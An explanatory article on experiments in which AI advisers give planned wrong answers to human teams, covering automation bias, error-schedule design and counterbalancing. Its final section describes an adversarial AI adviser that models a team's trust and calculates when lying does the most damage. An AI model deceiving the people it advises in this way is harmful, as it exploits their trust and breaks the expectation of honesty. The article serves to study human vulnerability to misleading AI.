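# Human-AI team deception experiments: how misleading AI cues are designed and what they show about team safeguards

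## What a team deception experiment is

In a human-AI team deception experiment, researchers make an AI adviser or teammate give wrong output at chosen moments, show that output to people who share a task, and record whether those people catch the error. Psychologists, computer scientists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) run these experiments, and the participants include students, doctors and online volunteers. Few of the experiments have put a misleading AI into a group whose members can talk to one another. Much of the evidence comes from people who worked alone, or from groups that researchers formed afterwards by combining separate answers.

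In an invented example of a trial, Ruth, Omar and Piet screen X-ray images of luggage at separate desks. One image shows a bag that holds a hairdryer, a coil of cable and nothing forbidden. Each of them enters an answer before seeing the AI's output. Ruth and Omar choose "clear", and Piet chooses "search". The software then draws a red frame around the hairdryer and labels it a prohibited item, and they answer again. Ruth stays with "clear" and Piet with "search", but Omar switches to "search". The majority decides for the team, so the team wrongly sends the bag for a search.

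The experimenter scores the individual answers and the team's answer separately. The number of correct individual answers fell from two out of three to one. The team's answer went from right to wrong because Omar held the deciding vote. The two scores don't always change together. If all three members had been right at the start, Omar's switch would have lowered the individual score, but the team's answer would still have been right.

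The red frame is a misleading cue, an AI output that the experimenter has arranged to be wrong and that participants may take as help. Image 31 is a wrong-cue trial, a single decision on which the AI's output is wrong. The answers the three entered before the frame appeared are their independent first answers. Omar and Piet finish with the same mistake, but only Omar got it from the AI. Without the first answers, the experimenter would have attributed both mistakes to the frame. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure based on this distinction: the rate of "negative consultations", cases in which wrong output overturns a judgement that had been right. Collecting first answers has a drawback, since people who have already committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than people who see the AI's output first.

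### The four parts

A team deception experiment needs a task with a known right answer, an AI that is usually right, errors planned in advance, and a comparison condition. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA, describes an experiment in which all four are easy to see.

Eighty students, working alone, flew a simplified flight simulation. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press, while the other half faced the same events without it. The gauges and map were always accurate, and the students knew this. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

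Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18, so the events were not simply easy to overlook. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka treats this second figure as descriptive because students without the aid never received those instructions and so can't serve as a comparison. The luggage task does allow a comparison, since an unaided screener can also mistake a hairdryer for a weapon. The experimenter can show image 31 to other teams without a frame, and the difference between the error rates is the increase in errors that the frame caused.

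Across all 100 events, the students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it (88.67 against 83.68). An experimenter who reported only the events where the aid failed would make a modestly useful aid look harmful. The overall result depends on how many errors the experimenter plans as much as on the aid itself.

The AI is usually right because people stop listening to an adviser they have caught making mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US Military Academy cadets with the general public, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that participants made more over-reliance errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Experimenters can therefore begin with a warm-up phase, a series of trials in which the AI is mostly or always right, so that participants come to trust it.

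In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chat with one participant at a time and argue for an assigned answer to questions on physics, probability and logic. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently wrong model 21% of the time and on a consistently right one 67% of the time. When they never learned it, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. So a good record matters when people can check it, but a misleading adviser may not need one in a task without feedback.

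### Who deceives whom

"Deception" in these studies can mean that the AI's output misleads the team or that the experimenter misleads participants about the AI, and a study can involve one without the other.

Skitka told her students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information. She withheld only which events it would get wrong, and they still followed nearly four in six of its wrong instructions. In a drone-surveillance experiment reported in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) similarly told participants that the AI was not perfect and that the final judgement was theirs. Evidently people will follow an AI's errors even when nobody has made false claims about how good it is.

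Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, instead concealed the AI's presence by not mentioning it. They put people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. In some groups, one or two of the three were AI agents with names such as Kevin or Stuart. The researchers gave these agents a supportive or contrarian manner but did not plan for them to be wrong. In a similar experiment with 224 students, *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), the researchers explicitly told participants that they would work with "two other online students", which was untrue for everyone whose group included an AI. Researchers can also do the opposite and have a hidden person play the part of the AI, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method.

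Some experiments combine both kinds. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. Working alone, each of 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The suggestions were right on the first ten images, which were a warm-up, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Strictly, the result concerns how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and Sánchez notes that the planned error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

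The cover story is what researchers tell participants about the study and the AI before they take part, whether true or false. Debriefing is the conversation or notice afterwards in which the researchers explain what was concealed or false, and why. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full debriefing at the end.

### Random, systematic and hostile errors

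Suppose the luggage software is wrong on one bag in ten. If its errors are random, they can fall on any bag. If they are systematic, it might put a red frame around every hairdryer and get everything else right. The software could also be an adversarial assistant, an AI adviser that someone has programmed to lower the team's score while appearing helpful. It could give correct advice until the team is split on a bag, then put a wrong frame on that one. The error rate can be identical in all three cases, and the red frame can look the same on any single trial.

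Over many trials, a team facing random errors can learn only how often to doubt the software. If the fault is systematic, people can learn a more useful rule, such as "ignore it on hairdryers", provided they find out the right answers and see enough hairdryers. Outside the laboratory, they often don't get that feedback or enough examples. Sánchez cites an audit of a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and so identified too few Black patients for extra care. The algorithm was accurate by its makers' standard, and its users could not see the choice that caused the fault. An adversarial assistant's pattern of errors is even harder to learn, because its designer can change it once people notice.

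Research on hostile AI has mostly left out the human user. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks (deliberate manipulations that make an AI system err) and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. The vocabulary is also confusing. Baker and colleagues use "deceptive AI" for a coloured marker on a screen, and "deceptive" describes the marker's effect on the people who saw it.

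### Automation bias

Omar's switch looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation, where airlines and regulators had automated cockpits heavily to reduce human error. In the 1990s, psychologists including Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois asked whether the new aids were causing errors of their own. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) defined the bias as the use of automated cues as a shortcut that replaces "vigilant information seeking and processing". They pointed to signs of it in pilots' reports, flight simulations with pilots and experiments with students.

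The group distinguished two forms of the bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as Omar did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine fails to flag it. If the bag had held a knife and the software had drawn no frame, a screener who waved it through might have been relying on the lack of a frame. Sánchez describes a recent case of omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, and on the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately rich in errors, but it suggests that an experimenter who plans only false alarms will test only one of the two forms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes both forms in its account of the bias, and adds that the bias's size and persistence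 appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Whether "bias" is a fair word depends on the experiment's design. If the software is right on 95 bags in 100 and Omar on 80, switching to its answer is reasonable, even when that answer turns out to be wrong. Skitka's experiment ruled out this defence because her students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so they had no good reason to follow the aid against the gauges. Most tasks have no second source that is always right. Alberdi et al. also warn that terms like "over-reliance" can hide several different causes of error, and that training, a favoured remedy, does not address them all. For example, Omar may not have looked at the hairdryer again, or he may have looked and trusted the frame over his own eyes.

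It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Jones and colleagues found that participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%), but the human advisers were other participants who came up with their own arguments, so the gap may reflect better arguments from the AI as well as a preference for machines.

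### Live teams, simulated teams and the shared adviser

In a live team, people work on the task together and can influence one another, as in the group chats that Yan and colleagues set up. A researcher makes a simulated team afterwards by combining the separate answers of people who never interacted. Ruth, Omar and Piet, at separate desks with a computer counting their votes, are in effect a simulated team. A researcher can easily form 1,140 different teams of three from twenty people who have each judged the same images, but the number of participants is still twenty.

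A simulated team also leaves out the effects of discussion. In a live team, Ruth might say "that's a hairdryer" and win Omar back, or Omar and Piet might keep arguing until she gives in. A simulation shows only the effect of the rule that combines their answers. That rule may be a simple majority or confidence weighting, which counts each answer in proportion to the person's stated confidence. A simulation is a poor model of a team that talks in person, but Baker and colleagues, who used simulated teams, argue that it suits remote operators who contribute to a joint decision without ever meeting.

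A team of either sort can help because different people tend to make different mistakes. If one screener is tired and another has never seen a particular kind of cable, they may misjudge different bags, and the others can outvote them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this error cancellation. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) says a majority vote helps only if each person does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated.

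A misleading cue can break both at once, because it pulls everyone towards the same wrong answer on the same bag. This produces correlated error, meaning mistakes that several people make on one item because they share a source. In the drone study, the majority vote on wrong-cue trials did worse than chance. Agreement is normally a reason for confidence, but here it shows only that everyone saw the same frame. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), on AI in forecasting, points out that many people consult one authoritative AI source, each in private. This makes correlated error hard to notice, because their answers may look like separate opinions to a team leader.

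People's errors overlap even without an AI, because nearly everyone gets some items wrong. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who had no AI scored 77.8% on average, and simulated groups of three drawn from them scored 82.1%. With fully independent errors, the groups would have scored 87.4%. Contact with an AI doesn't always increase the overlap. Participants who had AI help on the first fifteen cases and then worked without it formed groups that scored 93.2%, closer to their own independent benchmark of 95.8%. To measure a shared cue's effect on a team, an experimenter therefore has to compare the team with real people judging the same items without the cue. Comparing it with the theoretical figure would wrongly attribute to the AI overlap that was already there.

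## Planning which of the AI's answers will be wrong

Experimenters normally write a fixed schedule of errors before the experiment starts. It lists every trial in order, with the item people will see, the AI's output and whether that output is right. Every team then sees the same wrong answers at the same points, so no team does worse merely because its AI gave worse advice. The alternatives are to let an algorithm decide when errors occur during the session, or to use a real AI system and accept whatever mistakes it makes.

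A fixed schedule of wrong answers gives the experimenter the most control, but it also makes it easiest to design the experiment in a way that predetermines its result. For example, an AI that is right until people trust it, and then wrong in ways they can't check, will mislead nearly anyone.

### Ten right answers first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

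The fake product looked real and appeared to load each mammogram, evaluate it and show the result as a heatmap, a coloured overlay that readers could turn off. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, includes pictures of the interface. Only five of the radiologists were "very experienced", with more than 15 years of work on average.

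| Experience | Readers | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 images with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers graded two or three correctly on average, and very experienced readers five or six. When the suggestions were right, all three experience groups scored almost the same. An experimenter who tested only correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made little difference.

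The direction of the error also mattered. Dratsch and colleagues scored how far readers followed suggestions that were too high, meaning too alarming. Inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

The warm-up made the AI look more accurate than it was. An adviser that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later images, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. Even a radiologist who reasoned perfectly from the first ten images would have overestimated the AI. Some of the collapse in accuracy therefore came from radiologists responding sensibly to a record that the researchers had arranged. The result is still useful, because a hospital's software could also do well on its first patients and badly on later ones. But all 27 radiologists saw the AI get the same ten images right, so the experiment can't show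 how much the warm-up contributed to the collapse.

### Answering before the AI does

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) collected an independent first answer and found a much smaller loss. The 94 participants (54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones) looked for signs of injury or disease in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations drawn at random from a pool of 21, and each examination contained two or more images.

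For each image, participants first said whether they saw anything abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI and answered again. At the end of the examination, they saw the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its percentage confidence, and gave a final answer.

The AI was real, and its errors were unplanned. It had performed well on its original test images, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study, which came from an Australian hospital. When its diagnosis was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5% overall, from 59.0% to 49.4% among students, and from 68.6% to 64.3% among qualified radiographers.

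These numbers are shaky. The researchers report statistically significant effects of the AI's feedback on examinations where it was right and on those that showed disease or injury, but not on those where it was wrong. The students' loss amounts to about five of 53 final answers. The before and after figures also measure different things, because the first answers were about single images and the final answers were about a whole examination, after the participant had seen all its images. Seeing the extra images may have helped people and hidden some of the harm.

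Even so, a loss of about 5 points is much smaller than the 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment. Part of the gap arises because the two studies made different comparisons. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so their figure includes whatever the right suggestions added. Rainey and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the AI's feedback. In their study, a right diagnosis raised accuracy by 13.4 points and a wrong one lowered it by 4.8. The 18.2-point difference between those effects is the closer equivalent of the mammography result, but it is still much smaller.

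The first answer could explain the rest, since people may defend an opinion they have already entered. Rainey and colleagues suggest that qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less than students did, may have become anchored to their initial decision. Students reported changing their minds after the AI's diagnosis about 33% of the time, and qualified radiographers about 19%.

The AIs' reputations also differed. The mammography product started with ten right answers, whereas the radiography AI had no such run and was wrong on 43% of the pool. Trust in the radiography AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. The kinds of mistake differed too, because a wrong suggestion on a scale with several grades can be close to the reader's own view, while on a yes-or-no question it is the opposite answer. In the radiography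 study, 43% of participants used a mobile phone, which may help explain why they weren't very accurate even before the AI's feedback.

The two studies differed in all these ways at once, and any of the differences could have produced the gap, so the studies are not good evidence that answering first protects people. To test that, an experimenter would have to give similar readers the same images and suggestions, and randomly choose which readers answer first.

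### Giving each case a right and a wrong version

The radiography study also shows a problem with using an AI's natural errors, because the AI tended to fail on cases that people found easier. Before any feedback, participants scored 49.2% on the examinations that the AI got right and 62.3% on those it got wrong. Their final scores were 62.6% when the AI was right and 57.5% when it was wrong, so comparing only the final scores would understate how much the AI's correctness mattered.

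Planned errors can have the opposite problem. If the experimenter puts the wrong suggestions on the hardest images, people will do badly on those images with or without an AI.

One remedy is to prepare two versions of every case, identical except that the AI is right in one and wrong in the other. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, with 15 invented breast-imaging cases and 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). They made two forms of the survey, and each case had a right AI estimate of cancer risk on one form and a wrong estimate on the other. Each resident completed one form, chosen at random, and so saw every case once. With this method, called counterbalancing, a hard case affects the results for right and wrong estimates equally.

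Residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Almost all of the difference came from the ten residents earlier in their training, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Training doesn't always protect people, since even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment lost 37 points. The schedules of wrong answers may explain some of the disagreement between that experiment and the residents' study. About half the estimates in the residents' study were wrong, and the study had no warm-up phase. The residents also read written descriptions of the findings, which a radiologist normally has to spot in the image, so wrong estimates were much easier to check.

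### How wrong to make the answer

The errors in the residents' study were also large, with the wrong risk estimates differing from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points (median 41). Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked the residents to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median rating of 1, so they had evidently noticed the errors. They might have missed smaller errors more often, though accepting a smaller error also does less harm.

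One experiment tested how nursing students and nurses respond to AI output that ranges from very good to very misleading. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The study compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, and the prediction and annotations together. According to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), the research appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025.

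*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most correct predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

The figures compare how far the AI moved people's concern with how well people told emergencies from non-emergencies without it. They don't count correct answers, so performance can fall by more than 100%. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the shift equals the gap, and performance is 100% worse. The nurses now rate an emergency as they would normally rate a patient in no danger. At 120% worse, the rating would be 3.4. A 60% gain would raise it from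 7 to 8.8.

So the figures don't mean that participants made twice as many errors, and they aren't comparable to the percentage-point losses in the X-ray studies. Nor do they prove that a bad prediction inherently has more influence than a good one. AI Frontiers reports that the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses handled easily alone. On those cases, bad predictions could worsen performance a lot, but good ones could improve it only a little.

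The experimenter should therefore record how large each planned error is, as well as whether there is one. Averaging all ten intensive-care cases would have mixed large gains with large losses, and the researchers argue for reporting strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately.

### Errors with a pattern

Participants in the studies discussed so far had no simple rule for predicting when the AI would fail, but those in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) did. Vicente and Matute invented a disease called Lindsay Syndrome and made images of "tissue samples", each a square of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for the disease, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone practised without AI until they could apply their rule.

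The main task had 60 images, ten for each of six mixtures of dark and light cells. A fictitious AI labelled every image positive or negative. It was right on five of the mixtures and always wrong on the sixth, which was 40% dark and 60% light. None of the images it got wrong appeared in the first ten trials, so that people would trust the AI before it failed.

Anyone could check the AI's labels by looking at the images. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those without AI help misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten problem images, while those with it misclassified 2.21. Both groups made almost no errors on the other mixtures, so the wrong labels were responsible for the difference.

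The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 images to classify after the AI was removed. With the AI, participants had misclassified 35% of the problem images, compared with 6% in the group that never had it. Without the AI, their error rate fell to 18%, still well above the other group's 5%. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed, a drop that was not statistically significant.

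Both of these experiments also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI tended to classify these images the way it had classified the problem images. They did so for an average of 2.91 of the five images in the second experiment and 3.72 in the third, compared with 2.15 and 2.65 for people who had never used it.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start paying attention again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI's mistakes. The images with no right answer support the second explanation, because inattention alone wouldn't push people's guesses in one direction.

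Because the effect lasts, an unaided baseline has to come before the AI appears. Otherwise, some of the AI's errors will still be in people's answers. Half the participants in the third experiment worked in this order, classifying 40 images unaided first. They misclassified 7% of the problem images unaided and 37% with the AI's advice, the same rate as people who had started with the AI, so practising unaided gave them no visible protection. This practice differs from giving an unaided answer first on every trial, because on the later images participants saw the AI's label and the sample together.

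A systematic error, confined to one kind of item, suits a study of whether people learn to recognize an AI's weakness or pick it up themselves. It is a poor choice for estimating how much harm wrong advice does in general, because the result would shift if people happened to find that kind of item, such as the 40/60 mixture, unusually confusing. Spreading the errors across many kinds of item is better for a general estimate.

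### How many errors to plan

The share of wrong answers in these studies ranges from 12% to 50%. Skitka's flight aid failed on 12 events in 100, Vicente and Matute's AI on 10 images in 60, and the mammography product on 12 of the 40 images after the warm-up. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

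Adding more wrong-cue trials often improves the statistics only slightly. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people made an average of 2.21 errors, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 3.17. Such a wide spread around such a low average means some people followed the AI most of the time and many hardly ever did.

If each person has a fixed tendency to follow wrong labels, and each wrong label is a separate test of it, then by a rough calculation about nine-tenths of the variation in scores comes from differences between people and a tenth from having only ten tests each. Planning 20 errors instead of ten would shrink the uncertainty in the group's average by about 2%, while doubling the number of participants would shrink it by 29%. Cutting the errors to five would widen it by only 4%.

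With only four or five wrong AI answers, a single odd item can dominate the result, and there are too few errors to compare false alarms with misses, or early errors with late ones. These are stronger reasons to include more errors than precision is. Timing can matter. In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, people who started with the AI made more mistakes on the second five problem images than on the first five. The researchers suggest fatigue, habit or growing trust as explanations. According to RSNA, readers in the mammography experiment also sped up as they went along, perhaps because they were practised or because they were checking less.

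The drawback of adding errors is that people notice them. In the tissue experiment with ten errors in 60 trials, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had detected mistakes. In the one with ten errors in 40 trials, 81% of participants did. The experiments differed in other ways, so the higher share of errors may not be the only reason. People misclassified about as many problem images in both experiments, so noticing that an AI makes mistakes evidently doesn't stop people from following it.

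If the AI makes too many errors, or errors that are too crude, participants may suspect that the experimenter planted them as a test. They will then check every answer far more carefully than they would at work. Doubting the AI itself does no harm to the design, because the experiment is meant to measure that doubt.

### A schedule for 60 trials

The following schedule is one reasonable way to measure how often a wrong or missing red frame misleads teams of three luggage screeners like Ruth, Omar and Piet. Its numbers come from arithmetic and judgement, not from an experiment that compared schedules.

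| Trials | AI output | Trials with a wrong cue | Right answer shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Right on all 10 | None | Yes |
| 11–35 | Right on 19, wrong on 6 | 13, 17, 20, 26, 29, 34 | No |
| 36–60 | Right on 19, wrong on 6 | 38, 43, 46, 51, 55, 59 | No |

The session has 60 bags. At half a minute each, they take 30 minutes, which most people can manage without their attention collapsing. Thirty of the bags contain a forbidden item, so neither "clear" nor "search" is a good default guess. The proportion at real airports is far lower, so the results may not hold outside the laboratory.

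The software is right on the first ten bags and on 48 of the 60 overall, or 80%. An adviser with that accuracy would get ten in a row right about 11% of the time, so the warm-up makes the software look better than it is but is still plausible. Twenty in a row would happen about 1% of the time. The screeners learn the right answer after each of the first ten bags so that they can see the software's good record and come to trust it. The instructions describe these bags as training, which explains why the feedback then stops.

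Twelve of the AI's cues are wrong. Six are false alarms, and six are misses, where a bag that holds a forbidden item gets no frame. Each half of the main phase has three of each, so the experimenter can compare the two kinds of error and see whether either becomes more effective over time. Each combination of error type and half needs at least three bags, because with only one or two, a single strange image could decide the comparison.

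With four wrong cues, each combination would have only one bag. With 24, the software would be right only 60% of the time, and teams would soon have good reason to ignore it or wonder about the experimenter's intentions. Money for a larger study should go toward more teams before more wrong cues.

The wrong cues are spaced irregularly, three to six trials apart, because a regular rhythm would be easy to spot and two errors in a row would draw attention to both. The first comes at trial 13 rather than trial 11 so that the software doesn't start failing just as the feedback stops.

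The 24 test bags are split into two sets of 12. Half the teams see the first set with wrong cues and the second with right ones, and the other half see the reverse. The sets also swap places in the running order between the two groups, so every team gets the wrong cues on the same trials. This design borrows the residents' study's solution to the problem of hard cases. Each set should contain many different objects, so that teams can't simply learn to ignore the AI on one kind of object, such as hairdryers.

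Before the study, a separate group should judge the test bags without AI, and the experimenter should keep a set on which the group averages about 85% correct. A screener who looks carefully will then do slightly better than one who always follows the software and scores 80%. If the bags were much harder, always following the software would be the best strategy, and it would be unfair to call it bias. If the answers were obvious to everyone, the wrong cues would probably fool very few people. The false alarms should fall on objects that at least a few people in the separate group mistook for weapons, so that each error is one that software might plausibly make.

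This design uses three groups of teams. One works without the software, one sees its output straight away, and in the third, each member enters an independent answer before the output appears. Comparing the last two groups measures how far answering first changes the way people treat the advice. If the budget allows only two groups, the experimenter should keep the unaided one and choose between the other two. Having members answer first makes it possible to trace individual changes of mind, but it may also make those changes less common.

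A pilot with a few teams will show whether 12 errors are too many. At the end, before explaining the deception, the experimenter can ask participants what they think the study was about. If several answer that the software was wrong on purpose, the experimenter can cut the schedule to eight wrong cues, with two of each kind in each half, though the results will then depend more on each bag.

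## Building an AI adviser that chooses when to lie

With a fixed schedule, the wrong frame appears on bag 31 regardless of whether the screeners agree with each other or still trust the software. Someone who wanted to harm the team would consider both when choosing the moment to mislead it.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an AI adviser that chooses when to lie and tested it on live teams. Before each answer, the program predicts how a right or wrong answer would change the team's trust in it, then gives whichever answer should harm the team more over later rounds. A "lie" here is a wrong answer that the program gives even though it has the right one.

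### How a round worked

Seventy-five university students took part in person, in teams of three. Each of the 25 teams played 25 rounds of multiple-choice trivia. At the start of a round, the team chose an easy, medium or hard question. Each player answered it privately and rated their confidence, which gave the researchers an independent first answer from each player in every round. The players then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question in a text chat, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. At the end of the round, they learned the right answer and their score.

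The researchers told the players to form their own opinion of the AI. It was right 75% of the time for the first 10 rounds and adversarial for the last 15. Nobody told the players about the change.

The AI only posted an answer and never joined the chat, but an answer alone can influence people. In one chat that Musaffar and colleagues reproduce, two players had chosen Berkshire and the third had chosen Hertfordshire. The AI, which had been right in all three earlier rounds, also chose Hertfordshire. One of the Berkshire players switched to Hertfordshire "only because AI" had picked it. The player who had chosen Hertfordshire from the start raised their confidence from 2 to 4 out of 7.

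### The influence-point score

Each player has one point to divide among the four members of the team, and may keep some of it. The team's score for the round is the sum of the points placed on members who were right, so it runs from 0 to 3. In symbols:

Score = Σ Aij · pj

Here Aij is the share that player i gives to member j, pj is 1 if member j was right and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all three players and all four members.

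Suppose two players are right and one is wrong. All three players give the AI 0.3, the wrong player 0.2 and the two right players 0.5 between them. If the AI sides with the wrong player, only the 0.5 counts, and the team scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the AI is right, its 0.3 counts too, and the team scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the lie lowers the team's score by 0.9 points.

Without the AI, the team would score 2.14 if the players spread its 0.3 over the three humans in the same proportions as before. So an honest AI adds 0.26 to the team's score this round, and a lying one takes away 0.64.

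A majority vote records only whether the team's answer changed, whereas the points also show a partial loss of confidence in the right answer. Musaffar and colleagues designed the score to encourage players to judge one another accurately, but it does so imperfectly because the best strategy is to put the whole point on the most likely answer. A player who thinks the AI's answer is 60% likely to be right, and a rival answer 40%, can expect 0.6 points from putting everything on the AI's answer and only 0.52 from splitting the point 60/40. A small change in belief can therefore shift the whole point to another answer, while players who hedge by spreading their points lower the team's expected score. This makes the points only a rough measure of trust.

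### A formula for trust

To plan its lies, the program needs a forecast of how players will share out their points. Musaffar and colleagues built two versions of it. The first uses a formula that Guo and Yang published in 2021 for one person working with one robot. It treats trust as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters:

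trust ~ Beta(1 + ws·ns, 1 + wf·nf)

The person has seen ns successes and nf failures. The weights ws and wf set how strongly each success and each failure counts. Average trust is the first parameter divided by the sum of both parameters.

With ws = 1 and wf = 2, a failure counts twice as much as a success. For an AI that has been right eight times and wrong twice, trust follows Beta(9, 5), with an average of 9/14, or 0.64. The table shows how trust changes as the same AI fails three more times. Its last column converts trust into a share of a player's points, assuming the player's trust in each of the three humans stays at 0.5.

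| AI's record | Distribution | Average trust | Share of the player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong | Beta(9, 5) | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 8 right, 3 wrong | Beta(9, 7) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 8 right, 4 wrong | Beta(9, 9) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 right, 5 wrong | Beta(9, 11) | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Each failure lowers trust less than the one before because the AI's record is longer. But trust also recovers slowly. If it fell to 0.45, the AI would need 11 right answers in a row to bring it back to 0.64, and the adversarial phase lasted only 15 rounds.

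Musaffar and colleagues extended the formula to teams by giving the AI and the human players different weights and scaling each player's trust to add up to 1. They estimated the weights after round 10. The honest phase therefore built trust, provided a baseline score, and supplied the data for the attack.

The second version replaces the formula with a small neural network, trained on earlier games to predict the points directly. Its inputs are the round number, who is right in the current round, and how often each member was right over the last five rounds. The researchers tested the models by leaving out one team at a time and predicting its behaviour from the others, and the network did best. Compared with assuming equal shares, the formula was slightly better at predicting the team's total score but worse at predicting how players divided their points.

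In the version presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) judged the formula more favorably, writing that it "does not lag too far behind" the network. They may also have changed the formula, because Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, an online summary of the conference version, describes a simpler one without the random draw.

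### Deciding when to lie

A lie lowers the score now, but it also lowers trust, so later lies will do less harm. The program weighs the immediate harm against the loss of trust using dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of a game to find the best move at each stage. It plans the whole game with the formula, but only five rounds ahead with the network, which needs more computing.

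The two versions also measure harm differently. The formula-based attacker tries to maximize the gap between the score the team would have had without an AI and the score it gets with one (0.64 in the worked round), with an added penalty that depends on its ratio of right to wrong answers. The network-based attacker tries to minimize the team's score.

Suppose the AI has eight right answers and two wrong ones, and the team is split as in the worked round. Lying now lowers the team's score by 0.9 points compared with telling the truth. It also reduces the AI's share of each player's points in the next round to 0.27, compared with 0.31 after a right answer. If the team is split again and the AI lies again, the smaller share means the second lie does about 0.07 points less damage. The attacker would have to lose that amount on 12 later lies before the first lie stopped being worthwhile, and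 the amount shrinks as the AI's record gets longer. With these weights, the attacker does best by lying at nearly every opportunity, though waiting would be better if players punished failures much more harshly.

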